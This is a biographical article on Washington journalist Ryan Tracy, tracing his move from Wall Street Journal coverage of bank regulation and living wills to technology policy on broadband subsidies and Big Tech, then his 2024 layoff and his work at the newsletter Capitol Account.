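# Ryan Tracy: a Washington reporter's career from bank regulation to technology policy

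## His career as job notices record it

Ryan Tracy is an American journalist who covers financial regulation in Washington. He reported for the Wall Street Journal's Washington bureau from December 2010 until the paper laid him off in February 2024. He then joined Capitol Account, a subscription newsletter on the same subject.

Most of the outline of Tracy's career comes from three job notices, short trade-press items announcing that a news organisation has hired, moved or laid off a journalist. All three appeared on Talking Biz News, a trade site that follows business journalists. They date from May 2019, when he changed beats (the subjects or institutions a reporter covers), February 2024, when the Journal laid him off, and April 2024, when he found his next job.

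### From Trenton to the technology beat

Tracy, a New Jersey native, began by covering local government for the Times of Trenton. He also worked as a staff writer at Newsweek. The notices give no dates for either job, but both came before he started at the Journal in December 2010, according to Roush (2019), in *WSJ reporter Tracy to cover tech policy*. He has a history degree from the University of Pennsylvania and a master's from the Columbia University Graduate School of Journalism.

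His first beat at the Journal was energy and environmental policy, which he covered for two years during the Obama administration. His subjects included solar industry subsidies and environmental rules. No individual article from that time appears in the notices, making it the least documented part of his record at the paper.

He moved next to bank regulation, probably around the end of 2012. No source dates the move directly, so this estimate counts two years from December 2010. Since "two years" may well be a round figure, the estimate could be off by some months either way. By that estimate, he covered bank regulation for roughly six and a half years, longer than either of his other Journal beats. He followed the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and other supervisors as they carried out the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that rewrote financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, and covered the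 fights in Congress over changing it.

On 9 May 2019 Roush announced that Tracy was "now covering technology policy", so Tracy may have changed beats some days or weeks earlier. His new beat was the government's dealings with the largest American technology companies, including on antitrust bills and online speech.

During the pandemic Tracy also joined a team of Journal reporters covering the Paycheck Protection Program, which provided forgivable federal loans to keep small businesses' staff on the payroll in 2020 and 2021. His beat was technology by then, but banks handed out most of the money, and he may have been on the team because he had previously covered bank regulation.

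| Date | Post or beat | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2010 | Times of Trenton (local government); Newsweek (staff writer) | No dates for either job |
| December 2010 | Wall Street Journal: energy and environmental policy | Stated outright |
| About the end of 2012 | Bank regulation | Inferred from "two years" on energy |
| May 2019 | Technology policy | Date of the announcement |
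| 2020 or 2021 | Paycheck Protection Program team, alongside technology | Inferred from the program's own dates |
| 1 February 2024 | Layoff | Inferred from "Thursday" and the Journal's memo |
| 2 April 2024 | Capitol Account: financial regulation | Date of the announcement |

All three notices behind this chronology come from one site, and the two from 2024 are largely the same text. *Tracy, ex WSJ, joining Capitol Account* (Roush, 2024) repeats the February sentences about the energy beat, the banking beat, the early jobs and the degrees almost word for word, but omits the list of technology subjects and the Paycheck Protection Program. Where those two notices agree, they therefore count as one piece of evidence, and the layoff notice is the only source for the pandemic assignment.

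The May 2019 notice is a somewhat better check. It is worded differently from the other two and includes details they lack, such as the month Tracy started at the Journal and how long he covered energy. It agrees with them on his employers, his degrees and the order of his beats. But trade notices are often based on a biography supplied by the subject or the employer, and all three of these probably were. If so, they agree partly because they share a source.

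This gives little reason to doubt the chronology. A reporter has little to gain from inventing old employers on a site that his colleagues read, and a stint from late 2010 to early 2024 does span three presidencies, as Talking Biz News said. But the trade site is the only source for the Trenton and Newsweek jobs, the two degrees and the December 2010 start. An old Newsweek or Trenton byline could confirm the early jobs, though it would need some further matching detail because "Ryan Tracy" is not a rare name. The banking and technology beats are better supported, since other people cited and summarised the articles he wrote on them.

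### The layoff of 1 February 2024

The layoff notice gives the day only as "Thursday", but other items from the same week indicate that it was 1 February 2024. Roush (2024), in *WSJ editor Tucker on DC layoffs*, published a memo that Emma Tucker, the Journal's editor in chief, sent to the staff that day. IAPE 1096, the union that represents Journal reporters, responded the next morning with a statement that said the cuts had happened "yesterday" (Roush, 2024, *Dow Jones union statement on WSJ layoffs*). Talking Biz News' *Newsletter editor Gonzalez among the WSJ layoffs* lists the site's items in sequence, and the Tracy notice appears two places from the union statement, among similar notices about his colleagues.

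The Journal made more cuts less than four months after the February round, but according to National Review, they fell mostly on a team of 17 reporters who covered breaking news around the country. Tracy covered technology policy in the Washington bureau, so he would have lost his job in February.

In her memo, Tucker reorganized the bureau to concentrate on politics, policy, defense, law, intelligence and national security. She closed its business team, its US–China relations team and its news desk, and put the reporters who covered the Federal Reserve and the economy under an editor in New York. Tracy probably belonged to the business team, since he wrote about companies and their regulators, but neither the memo nor the notices place him there. Tucker wrote that other teams in the newsroom would take over the closed teams' stories, and she invited people who had lost their posts to apply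 for a new investigative team in Washington.

Counts of the people who lost their jobs range from nearly 20 to more than 30. The Daily Beast's *The Wall Street Journal Slashes D.C. Staff in Newsroom Shake-Up* reported nearly 20, and Will Sommer of the Washington Post, quoted by the Dreier Roundtable, reported roughly 20. The union gave a total of more than 30, including 17 reporters and columnists it represented and at least 13 editors it did not.

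The gap comes mostly from the number of editors counted. The Daily Beast reported the same union figure for writers, 16 reporters and one columnist, but said the number of editors was unclear. The union was in contract talks and had an incentive to stress the damage, but its count is specific, and National Review later also arrived at about 30. The best estimate is 30 or slightly more, excluding any senior reporters who took a package under pressure, which the union alleged was also happening.

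In the union's bitter account of the day, managing editor Liz Harris and three other senior editors came into the bureau at 10:30 a.m., and Harris told the staff that invitations to individual meetings would arrive by noon. Some came later, so a few people wrongly believed they were safe, and the last meetings took place close to 4 p.m. The Daily Beast, relying on two sources of its own, also described an opening meeting of about five minutes that explained little.

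The Journal made the cuts just after its parent company, News Corp, reported higher profits, so money trouble does not explain them. The Daily Beast contrasted them with layoffs at the Washington Post and the Los Angeles Times, which were struggling financially, and the union called them gratuitous because of News Corp's profits. Tucker presented the cuts as structural, and the range of people who lost their jobs fits that explanation better than a judgement on any one reporter's work.

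The Journal also laid off Andrew Ackerman and David Harrison that day. Ackerman covered how Washington oversees Wall Street, with a focus on bank regulation, housing and consumer finance, according to Talking Biz News. Harrison covered the Federal Reserve. Tracy was the paper's technology policy reporter but had spent years on bank regulation. The layoffs made it an unusually good time for a small publication devoted to financial regulation to hire.

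### Capitol Account

Roush announced Tracy's new job at Capitol Account on 2 April 2024, two months after the layoff, but did not give a start date. Roush described Capitol Account as a daily newsletter on the intersection between Washington and finance. The job took Tracy back to financial regulation after almost five years away.

Robert Schmidt started the newsletter after 20 years as a reporter at Bloomberg News, according to *Capitol Account*, its entry in Reletter, a commercial newsletter directory. Fortune's author page, *Robert Schmidt*, gives some independent support for his Bloomberg background. It carries two articles he wrote for Bloomberg, one from November 2020 about Black bankers pressing the Biden administration for senior appointments and one from August 2021 about the risks that Chinese companies must disclose to American investors, so he was still there in the summer of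 2021. Reletter counted 827 issues by about late February 2026. At four or five issues a week, the first would have appeared sometime in 2022, or earlier if the newsletter skipped more weeks than this estimate allows for.

Capitol Account sells subscriptions through Substack, a platform where writers sell newsletters directly to readers. It ranked 42nd among paid finance newsletters there when Reletter recorded its position. The number of subscribers is not public, and who they are mostly has to be inferred. The likely audience is lobbyists, lawyers, bank executives and regulators. The newsletter offers group rates, which suggests that offices buy it as well as individuals. Its interviews are with specialists and aimed at other specialists, and the interviewees' employers like to share them. SIFMA's *Capitol Account Q&A* (2024) reprinted a conversation with the head of SIFMA, the main trade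 association for American investment banks, broker-dealers and asset managers. Mayer Brown's *A Former Trump Economic Aide on the Busy Year in Financial Regulation* (2025) advertised an interview with the managing partner of the law firm's Washington office, who had worked at the Federal Reserve and in the White House.

A single issue gives a fair idea of what Tracy's employer, Capitol Account, produces. *Countering an Administration 'Hell-Bent on Attacking Investor Rights'* (21 November 2025) opens with a long interview, a regular Friday feature. The guest was Laura Posner, a lawyer who sues companies on behalf of investors and a former New Jersey securities regulator. She attacked two recent moves by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the securities markets. One assured companies going public that they could force shareholders into private arbitration,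 and the other largely ended the agency's review of shareholder proposals for that season. The interviewer put the opposing case to her more than once, for instance by raising the complaint that many shareholder resolutions have little to do with running a business, and by asking why so few companies were objecting if they disliked the changes as much as she claimed.

Short news items follow the interview. One covered a new rule requiring examiners at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that supervises how lenders treat ordinary customers, to begin each inspection by reading a "humility pledge" aloud. Capitol Account pointed out that the bureau had carried out few inspections that year because its acting director had put most of the examiners on leave. Another item previewed a vote on the supplementary leverage ratio, which sets a bank's minimum capital as a share of all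 its assets, regardless of their risk. Unnamed sources told the newsletter that the final version would closely follow the proposal. This was a modest piece of original reporting, but a bank's lobbyist would pay to know it a few days early. The issue closes with a calendar of the following week's official meetings.

The headlines from early 2026 cover similar topics, including a White House effort to enlist banks in immigration enforcement, a court case over mass firings at the consumer bureau, and a proposed rule on stablecoins (digital tokens that hold a fixed value, usually one dollar). Others are about President Trump's accusation that JPMorgan had closed customers' accounts unfairly, and "Trump Accounts", a new kind of savings account for children.

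It is hard to tell which of these pieces Tracy wrote. In the November 2025 issue, the interview questions appear under the newsletter's name and the news items have no byline. A note between the two lists "Rob" and "Ryan" as contacts, with email addresses that match Robert Schmidt and Ryan Tracy. Reletter also lists only these two as authors and calls Tracy a co-writer. Capitol Account is probably a two-person newsroom, and Tracy probably contributes to much of what it publishes, but the lack of individual bylines makes his work since 2024 harder to trace than his work at the Journal.

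Banking With Interest (2025), a podcast about banking, confirms from outside the trade site that he was at Capitol Account. It introduced him as covering financial regulation and banking there when he was a guest on 26 March 2025. He explained why the Trump administration had unexpectedly turned on the Community Development Financial Institutions Fund, a Treasury program that supports lenders in poorer communities and has had backing from both parties.

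It is unconfirmed whether he still writes for the newsletter in December 2026. The last firm date is 21 November 2025, when the newsletter gave his address. Reletter's directory still listed him in about late February 2026, but it compiles its listings from around the web and could easily keep a name after the person has left.

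## Bank regulation: the agencies he covered and the stories that can be traced

Other writers credit Tracy by name with at least seven stories from his years on bank regulation. Four appear in the footnotes of one law review article, and three in a news digest from the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group for home lenders. The seven stories date from July 2015 to February 2017, about 19 months of a beat that lasted roughly six and a half years.

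These citations are a small and skewed sample of Tracy's work. The law review article deals with one part of the Dodd-Frank Act, so his stories on other subjects were not relevant to it, and the digest's editors presumably chose stories of interest to lenders. A citation is good evidence that a story existed and that somebody found it useful, but it does not show how much else he wrote or whether the story was typical of his work.

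### The agencies and their heads

Tracy wrote about "the officials in charge of overseeing Wall Street", as Roush put it in 2019, and focused on bank regulation and systemic risk (the danger that one firm's failure will spread through the financial system). Roush named five bodies whose actions Tracy explained and investigated.

Three of the agencies supervise banks directly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a federal charter, or licence. The Federal Reserve Board supervises state-chartered banks that are members of the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises those that are not, according to *Where Are All the New Banks* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014). The FDIC also insures deposits. The Fed has the broadest role because it also sets monetary policy and regulates the payment system and systemically important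 firms, according to a table from the Congressional Research Service (2017).

The other two are the Treasury and the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). The Treasury develops the administration's financial policy. The Treasury secretary chairs FSOC, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act to bring together senior officials from the agencies and watch for threats to the whole financial system. FSOC can vote by a two-thirds majority to designate a firm that is not a bank, such as an insurer, as systemically important, which subjects the firm to stricter rules.

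Janet Yellen, whose Senate confirmation hearing was in the fall of 2013, chaired the Fed for most of Tracy's time on the beat. Jerome Powell, who later succeeded her, was a Fed governor in June 2017. Jacob Lew was Treasury secretary by December 2013 and Steven Mnuchin by June 2017. Thomas Curry was Comptroller of the Currency in November 2012, when *Thanks to Dodd-Frank, Community Banks Are Too Small to Survive* (Bennetts, 2012) cited one of his speeches to argue against the law, which he was helping to carry out. Joseph Otting later held that post. Martin Gruenberg chaired the FDIC for most of the period.

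### Turning the law into rules

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 but left these agencies to work out much of the detail, which took years. The Volcker rule, which bars banks from trading for their own benefit and from owning hedge funds, took more than three years. Regulators adopted it on 10 December 2013, according to a Washington Post report in Americans for Financial Reform's *This Week in Wall Street Reform* (2013). Lew had said a few days earlier that it would prohibit bets like JPMorgan's "London Whale" trades, which the bank had presented as hedges.

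In April 2014 the Fed, the FDIC and the OCC jointly raised the capital that the eight largest banks must hold. Fortune (2014) reported the Fed's estimate that the banks would need another $68 billion by the end of 2017. The rule tightened the supplementary leverage ratio, which Capitol Account was still covering in November 2025.

None of the seven traceable stories is about either rule, though both rules fell within Tracy's beat. Of his work on Dodd-Frank, the easiest to find is his coverage of living wills, the plans that large financial firms must write for their own bankruptcy.

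### How a living will works

The law review article, *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime*, is by David Suska, then a law clerk to a federal appeals judge. Suska (2017) traces the requirement to the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Lehman had about $700 billion in assets and more than 7,000 legal entities. Its officials thought an orderly wind-down might take six months with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On 14 September they learned that no support was coming, and the firm filed for bankruptcy early the next morning.

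Bankruptcy normally freezes a company's contracts so that creditors cannot all seize its assets at once. Lehman's more than 900,000 derivatives positions were exempt from the freeze. Most of its trading partners rushed to end their contracts, then disputed who owed whom. In one case, Lehman claimed $484 million from a trading partner that claimed $217 million from Lehman. Two days after refusing to help Lehman, the government rescued the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan in exchange for 79.9 percent of the company. Congress wanted an alternative to both disorderly bankruptcies and bailouts.

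Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act required every bank holding company with more than $50 billion in assets, and every other firm that FSOC had designated, to explain how it could fail in an orderly way. The Fed and the FDIC set the details in a joint rule in November 2011. A firm had to describe its structure, its main trading partners and its strategy for reorganizing or liquidating. The plan could not assume extraordinary government help, and it had to work under three economic scenarios, ranging from normal to severely adverse. Each scenario specified about thirty variables for every quarter over three years.

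The Fed and the FDIC then reviewed the plan. If both found it "not credible", the firm had to fix it by a deadline. If the firm failed to do so, the agencies could impose tougher capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or restrict its growth and activities. If it still had no acceptable plan two years later, they could order it to sell parts of its business. Neither the Act nor the joint rule defined "credible", which gave the regulators wide discretion. Even an approved plan would not bind a bankruptcy court.

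The first big rejection came in August 2014, when the FDIC found the plans of eleven companies not credible. It had little force because sanctions required both agencies to agree, and the Fed declined to join the finding. The Fed instead warned the companies to improve their plans by July 2015.

Tracy's first traceable story covers that deadline. On 6 July 2015 he and Victoria McGrane reported that the big banks had refiled their plans after the rebuke. Suska cites the story as a source that regulators were using a word-search function to get through the documents. On 15 January 2016 Tracy and Leslie Scism covered a pitch that AIG and another insurer, Prudential, had made to regulators about their living wills. Suska cites this story for the length of the full, confidential plans, which were said to "run tens of thousands of pages". The public versions were typically 15 to 30 pages long.

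The decisions came on 13 April 2016, and Tracy had the only byline on the story that Suska cites. The Fed and the FDIC jointly rejected the plans of JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon, and gave them until October to submit better ones. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan and the Fed alone rejected Morgan Stanley's, so those two banks had until July 2017 to revise their plans. Citigroup's was the only plan that neither agency rejected. Fortune (2016) listed the same five joint rejections that day.

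The Journal reported on 12 April that the rejections were coming. Fortune carried a Reuters item about that report the next morning, *Regulators Set to Reject 'Living Wills' of Many Big U.S. Banks* (2016). Tracy may well have worked on the Journal's scoop, given what he published the day after it appeared, but Reuters credited only the newspaper, so the scoop does not count among the seven.

On 13 December 2016 Tracy reported the first sanction. Wells Fargo's revised plan had also failed, so the agencies barred the bank from creating new international units or buying nonbank subsidiaries. They wanted another plan by March 2017.

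Suska cited the FDIC's press release for the 2014 rejections, but he repeatedly cited these last two stories by Tracy for the outcomes in April and December 2016, which reasonably suggests that he trusted the reporting. Both stories covered decisions that the regulators had announced, so his citations don't make either one a scoop.

The regulators also published their letters to the banks in 2016, which detailed their objections. JPMorgan's model of how much cash it would need after a bankruptcy filing looked only seven days ahead. It also ignored the possibility that foreign governments would freeze money in the bank's subsidiaries, an obvious step when a foreign bank is failing.

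Whether living wills would help in a real crisis is still disputed. The economist Simon Johnson dismissed them as a "sham". Suska concedes that they cannot end the problem of banks that are too big to fail, but defends them for more modest benefits, such as giving regulators better information and encouraging executives to think about failure. The plans take considerable work to prepare. JPMorgan said that more than a thousand of its employees worked on its plan.

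The requirement is still in force, and in May 2026 the Fed and the FDIC published feedback on the 2025 plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller and an FDIC board member, abstained from the vote to release the feedback because he sees problems with the planning process, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026). In a speech that year, the OCC (2026) called for a new review of how well the plans are working after almost 16 years.

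### The banks' complaint about stress tests

Two more traceable stories concern the Fed's annual stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would still have enough capital after a severe recession. The Dodd-Frank Act required the Fed to test banks with more than $50 billion in assets, and banks with more than $10 billion to run their own tests, according to the Center for American Progress (2018). The test the Act required of the Fed used a standard assumption about dividends and left out share buybacks. Alongside it, the Fed ran a second exercise that examined each bank's own plans for paying out money to shareholders.

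On 1 September 2016, Glazer and Tracy reported in *Bank Groups Weigh Legal Challenge to Fed Stress Tests* that the industry was considering going to court. A big point of contention was the tests' opacity, which had practical consequences because a bank that cannot see how the Fed calculates losses cannot easily predict how much capital it will need.

Two weeks later Tracy wrote a follow-up alone, *Bankers Endorse Finding That Fed Stress Tests Likely Illegal* (Tracy, 2016). It covered a report by the Committee on Capital Markets and treated the bankers' support for the report as further evidence that some of them were considering a lawsuit. The Mortgage Bankers Association's digest gives only a headline and one sentence for each story, so it doesn't show the legal argument or whom Tracy interviewed.

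The Fed made a partial concession to the banks the following year. American Banker noted in June 2017 that Powell had promised "much more granular information" about the loss rates the Fed expected on particular kinds of loans. Bank groups still sued in December 2024, and *Holiday Stress Test* (Suderman, 2024) described the banks that week as "Fed up". Tracy and Emily Glazer had reported more than eight years earlier that the groups were considering a lawsuit.

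### The fight in Congress

Small banks had been asking Congress for relief since well before the Republicans won the White House. At a hearing on 3 December 2013, Linda Sweet, who ran a Sacramento credit union with $56 million in assets, testified that her compliance costs had "skyrocketed" and that she had cut back some services (House Small Business Committee, 2014). Doyle Mitchell, the head of a community bank in Washington, wanted easier rules for mortgages that a small bank keeps on its own books. He argued that a bank that will bear the loss itself already has every reason to check that the borrower can repay.

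Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, told the committee that the burden was smaller than this suggested. Small banks already had many exemptions, and only about 111 of the country's roughly 14,000 banks and credit unions were large enough for the new consumer bureau to examine. He thought the big banks' advantage in technology mattered more to small banks' survival than marginal compliance costs did.

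The best evidence on this point concerns new banks and mostly favors Levitin. Only four opened from 2010 to 2015, compared with an average of more than 130 a year from 1976 to 2009. At Yellen's confirmation hearing, Senator Pat Toomey had blamed regulation for the drop. Adams and Gramlich, two Fed economists, estimated that at least 75 percent of the drop would have happened without any change in the rules, since a weak economy and low interest rates had made new banks unprofitable. They could not determine how much regulation had contributed to the rest, and their study does not measure what regulation cost existing banks.

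The committee also put a Journal article into the record, "Tally of U.S. Banks Sinks to Record Low". It fits Tracy's beat, but the hearing's table of contents doesn't list a reporter.

The last of the seven traceable stories, *Republicans Are Poised to Roll Out Their Roll Back of Dodd-Frank Law*, dates from 5 February 2017, soon after President Trump took office. Witkowski and Tracy (2017) identified the main obstacle as the Senate, where Republicans held 52 seats and an overhaul would probably need 60 votes.

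They were right about the obstacle, as the Senate never passed the Financial CHOICE Act, a sweeping Republican bill that the House approved in June 2017. The administration did what it could through the agencies. The Treasury drafted a report with 101 recommendations for "tailoring" bank regulation and supervision, according to congressional testimony by Steele (2025), a critic of the effort.

The Senate passed a narrower bill with some Democratic support. It eased rules for banks and mortgage lenders and added some consumer protections on credit reporting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (S. 2155)* (2018). The House approved it on 22 May 2018, and Trump signed it that week. The law left most of the Dodd-Frank Act in place but raised the main asset threshold for the stricter rules from $50 billion to $250 billion,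 while giving the Fed some discretion to apply them to banks above $100 billion. Many regional banks therefore no longer had to write living wills. Supporters considered the old rules unjustifiably burdensome, while opponents thought Congress had weakened them needlessly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banking Policy Issues in the 116th Congress*.

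## Technology policy: what abstracts of his articles show

Most of the traceable evidence of Tracy's technology reporting comes from the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society, a nonprofit that follows communications policy. Its author page, *Ryan Tracy*, has abstracts of at least 19 of his Journal articles. The earliest covers a speech from October 2019, five months after he moved to the technology beat. The latest probably dates from late 2023, not long before his layoff. The page gives no publication dates, but most of the articles can be dated to within a month or two from the events they cover and from other sites that picked them up.

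### The agencies on the technology beat

Tracy's new beat involved different agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) promotes competition and protects consumers, which includes policing what companies do with personal data. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates communications networks, subsidizes some of them, and sets policy for licenses to use the radio spectrum, the frequencies that carry wireless signals.

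The Commerce Department has less power to make rules but a lot of money to distribute. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) was responsible for distributing more than $48 billion in broadband funds under the 2021 infrastructure law (Taglang, 2022, *NTIA Wants to Hear from You*). On other matters, the NTIA is "more of an adviser than a regulator", according to SecurityWeek.

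In late 2019 Tracy reported that the FCC and the Commerce Department were fighting openly over which frequencies to give to 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks. Commerce includes agencies that use spectrum for weather satellites, which are crucial for predicting hurricanes. The Transportation, Energy and Education departments had also objected to various FCC plans. As a banking reporter, Tracy had covered a similar split between the Fed and the FDIC over living wills.

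### Rural broadband subsidies

The abstracts best document his coverage of broadband, or high-speed internet. Several articles follow the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, which the FCC set up in 2020 to bring service to rural homes and small businesses. The fund could spend up to $20.4 billion over ten years, according to the Benton Institute's *Rural Digital Opportunity Fund*. The FCC planned to offer the first $16 billion in October 2020 through a reverse auction, in which companies compete to serve an area for the smallest subsidy.

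On 25 May 2020 Tracy reported that the FCC was about to begin a $16 billion push to expand broadband without knowing where the gaps in service were. A post on the technology news site Slashdot, *In $16 Billion Push To Expand Broadband*, reproduced part of the article, including its explanation of the problem. The FCC relied on internet companies to report where they offered service, and it mapped their answers by census block, the smallest area the Census Bureau uses. A company had to report a block as served if it could reach even one home or business there.

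The FCC's estimate that more than 94% of Americans, about 309 million people, had access to broadband was probably too high. If a cable company could reach one home in a rural block of 20, the FCC might count all 20 as having broadband. The block would then not get a subsidy, and the other 19 homes would stay unconnected.

The FCC acknowledged the flaw in its data, and one of its commissioners, Jessica Rosenworcel, was already asking for a delay. "You don't manage problems you cannot measure," she said. Tracy's article, published five months before the auction was due, connected the bad data to a particular spending decision. The FCC went ahead with the auction that year.

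Tracy had reported in February or March 2020 that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, wanted to use Starlink, its satellite internet network, to compete for the same money. Rivals objected that the technology was unproven. According to Brown in *Is SpaceX Starlink low latency?*, much depended on latency, the delay before data starts to arrive. Satellite services had traditionally been slow to respond because their signals had to travel so far, and SpaceX needed to persuade the FCC that Starlink was different.

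SpaceX won $886 million in subsidies. Community Networks mocked the award in *High Cost Of The “Bargain”* because it covered airport parking lots and traffic medians. Community Networks campaigns for locally run internet service and is unsympathetic to SpaceX, but poor maps would produce this kind of subsidy for empty ground.

The biggest winner was a less familiar company, LTD Broadband. Tracy and Anthony DeBarros reported on its troubles in June 2022, and the Benton Institute's *Daily Digest 6/22/2022 (Broadband Access)* (2022) has an unusually detailed abstract of their article. LTD had won rights to $1.3 billion, about a seventh of the $9.2 billion the FCC had dedicated to the program, to lay fiber-optic cable in parts of 15 states, beating local competitors in some places.

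More than 18 months after the program's launch, LTD had missed deadlines to get certified by local regulators in six of the states, so the FCC blocked its funds there. At least 275,000 people lived in the affected areas, a figure the reporters drew from census and FCC data and may have calculated themselves. LTD had asked for more time, the FCC had refused, and the company was appealing in four of the six states. FCC officials were still reviewing its ability to do the job in the other nine, although they had cleared more than 300 other bidders.

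The FCC rejected both LTD's and SpaceX's applications for the money on 10 August 2022, about seven weeks after the article. It had been examining LTD well before the article appeared, so Tracy and DeBarros probably did not cause the decision. Community Networks reported that the FCC doubted SpaceX's Starlink could consistently deliver broadband speeds to large numbers of customers.

Other winners also failed to deliver. The FCC later refused to offer them a "blanket amnesty" from penalties, according to *LTD Broadband*, Community Networks' collection of posts about the company. Blair Levin, who once ran the FCC's National Broadband Plan, described the program's rollout to KFF Health News as "a disaster". He blamed unreliable maps and the FCC's failure to check whether the winners knew how to build networks and could afford to. Tracy had reported on the maps before the auction, and his LTD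 article described a large example of the FCC's failure to check winners.

His most ambitious broadband article may be one from 16 June 2022 on why rural internet was still slow after several rounds of federal spending. According to Slashdot's *Why Rural Americans Keep Waiting for Fast Internet, Despite Billions Spent*, the Journal analyzed 1.4 million largely rural census blocks that earlier federal programs had covered. Many communities had been targets for upgrades at least twice. Benton lists the article under a different headline, but the opening sentences match.

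By then the government had a much larger program. In 2021 Tracy had written about the infrastructure bill, which would make internet companies publish details of their service in a format like a nutrition label, and offer low-cost plans if they took federal money to build networks. The resulting law included $42.5 billion to extend service to neglected areas. In about August 2022 he reported that this money was held up nearly nine months after approval, largely because officials did not know where to spend it. After the FCC went ahead with bad maps in 2020 and left people out, the government was now waiting for better maps, which delayed service for people who had none.

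Later articles covered other obstacles:

- Fights over utility poles were slowing construction, at a time when the government planned to spend at least $60 billion on broadband over a decade.
- Connecting the Winnebago Tribe's reservation in Nebraska with fiber could cost an average of $53,000 for each home or workplace, more than the assessed value of some of the homes.
- Charter Communications, a cable company, had received $3.01 billion of the $12.82 billion that the government had spent in two years on helping low-income households pay for internet service.

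The $12.82 billion came from the Affordable Connectivity Program, and Tracy kept working on that subject after he left the Journal. The Benton Institute also lists a paper under his name, *Broadband Affordability: What Should Change?*, which examines four criticisms of the program. In December 2024, after Tracy had joined Capitol Account, former FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly interviewed him about the program's structural problems in a videocast for the Free State Foundation, a think tank.

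SpaceX has done better in the $42.5 billion program. It lobbied the Trump administration to change the requirements, won some of the money in 2025, and by January 2026 was asking state regulators for more concessions, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Won Federal Internet Subsidies, Now Asks for Rule Changes* (2026).

### Facebook's $5 billion privacy settlement

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion over claims that it had broken its privacy promises to users. The case grew out of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained millions of Facebook users' data without their consent. The deal, which needed a judge's approval, also restricted some of Facebook's business decisions and put the company under continuing oversight.

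Tracy wrote at least two articles about that approval. In the first, from about January 2020, he reported that the judge was still weighing objections that the deal was inadequate. The second covered the approval itself, by Judge Timothy Kelly of the federal district court in Washington. The FTC and Facebook had both urged Kelly to accept the deal, while privacy advocates argued that it disregarded some of Facebook's illegal actions, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook’s $5 Billion Privacy Settlement Wins Court Approval*.

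Kelly issued the order late on Thursday, 23 April 2020. The abstract puts this ten months after the July announcement, but it was closer to nine. Either Benton or the Journal may have made the error.

The abstract also leaves out the most striking part of the ruling. Kelly called the way Facebook had allegedly broken the law "stunning", but deferred to the FTC's judgement on the penalty, according to MediaPost's *Facebook's $5 Billion Settlement With FTC Over 'Stunning' Privacy Violations Granted Approval*. Bloomberg Law's *Facebook’s Record $5B FTC Settlement Wins Court Approval* (2020) reports that Kelly also thought the case raised doubts about whether personal data laws were adequate, and warned that the court might not accept a similar deal if new allegations arose. Tracy may well have reported all this later in his article.

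The FTC viewed the deal more favorably. Its chairman, Joe Simons, quoted the court's description of the penalty as "by far" the largest the United States had ever obtained on the agency's behalf. He added that Facebook would now have to consider privacy at every stage of its operations. The record size of the fine does not resolve the critics' complaint, which was about whether the deal fit Facebook's conduct.

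### Congress and the largest companies

On 29 July 2020 the chief executives of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google's owner, Alphabet, testified before the House antitrust subcommittee. Members questioned them for more than five hours and accused them of unfair business practices. Tracy's article that week was about how little the two parties agreed on the problem. Democrats concentrated on the companies' alleged efforts to stifle competitors, while Republicans were more concerned about the companies' hold over information and public debate.

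The two complaints call for different laws. A ban on favoring one's own products would help a rival seller on Amazon, but it would not govern which posts Facebook leaves up. Tracy had already covered the argument about free expression in October 2019, when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a speech defending it against calls for tighter controls. Before the 2020 election, Tracy compared Donald Trump and Joe Biden on the same issues and concluded that the companies would probably face more scrutiny whoever won.

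In 2021 Tracy profiled Tim Wu, a law professor who played a key role in designing President Biden's executive order on business competition. Wu had helped write a similar order late in the Obama administration. That order led to only a handful of new regulations.

Congress came closest to acting with the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products and services over competitors'. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 16 to 6 on 20 January 2022. Tracy described the vote as a win for supporters of stricter regulation, but reported that several senators wanted changes before they would back the bill on the Senate floor. In June 2022 Benton's digest listed a CNET story about technology chief executives pressing Congress to oppose antitrust legislation. The bill was still waiting for a floor vote that August, and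 it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

### Artificial intelligence

Talking Biz News listed artificial intelligence among Tracy's subjects when The Wall Street Journal laid him off, but none of the 19 abstracts is about it. The best evidence that he covered it is an episode of the Journal's podcast, *OpenAI Boss Calls for AI Safety Standards at Senate Hearing* (2023), which names him as the technology policy reporter who joined the host, Zoe Thomas, on 17 May 2023 to discuss the previous day's Senate hearing.

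The witness was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He testified that government intervention would be "critical" to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful AI systems, according to O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*. He wanted lawmakers to create licensing and safety standards for advanced systems. Congress has yet to do so, and none of its three major proposals on frontier AI, the most advanced kind, was law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer (December 2026), in "The strongest AI bills yet".

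Tracy may also have written the Journal's article on the hearing, but this is unconfirmed. Tepper (2023) listed the article for Benton in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Calls on Lawmakers to Create Safety Standards* without naming an author.

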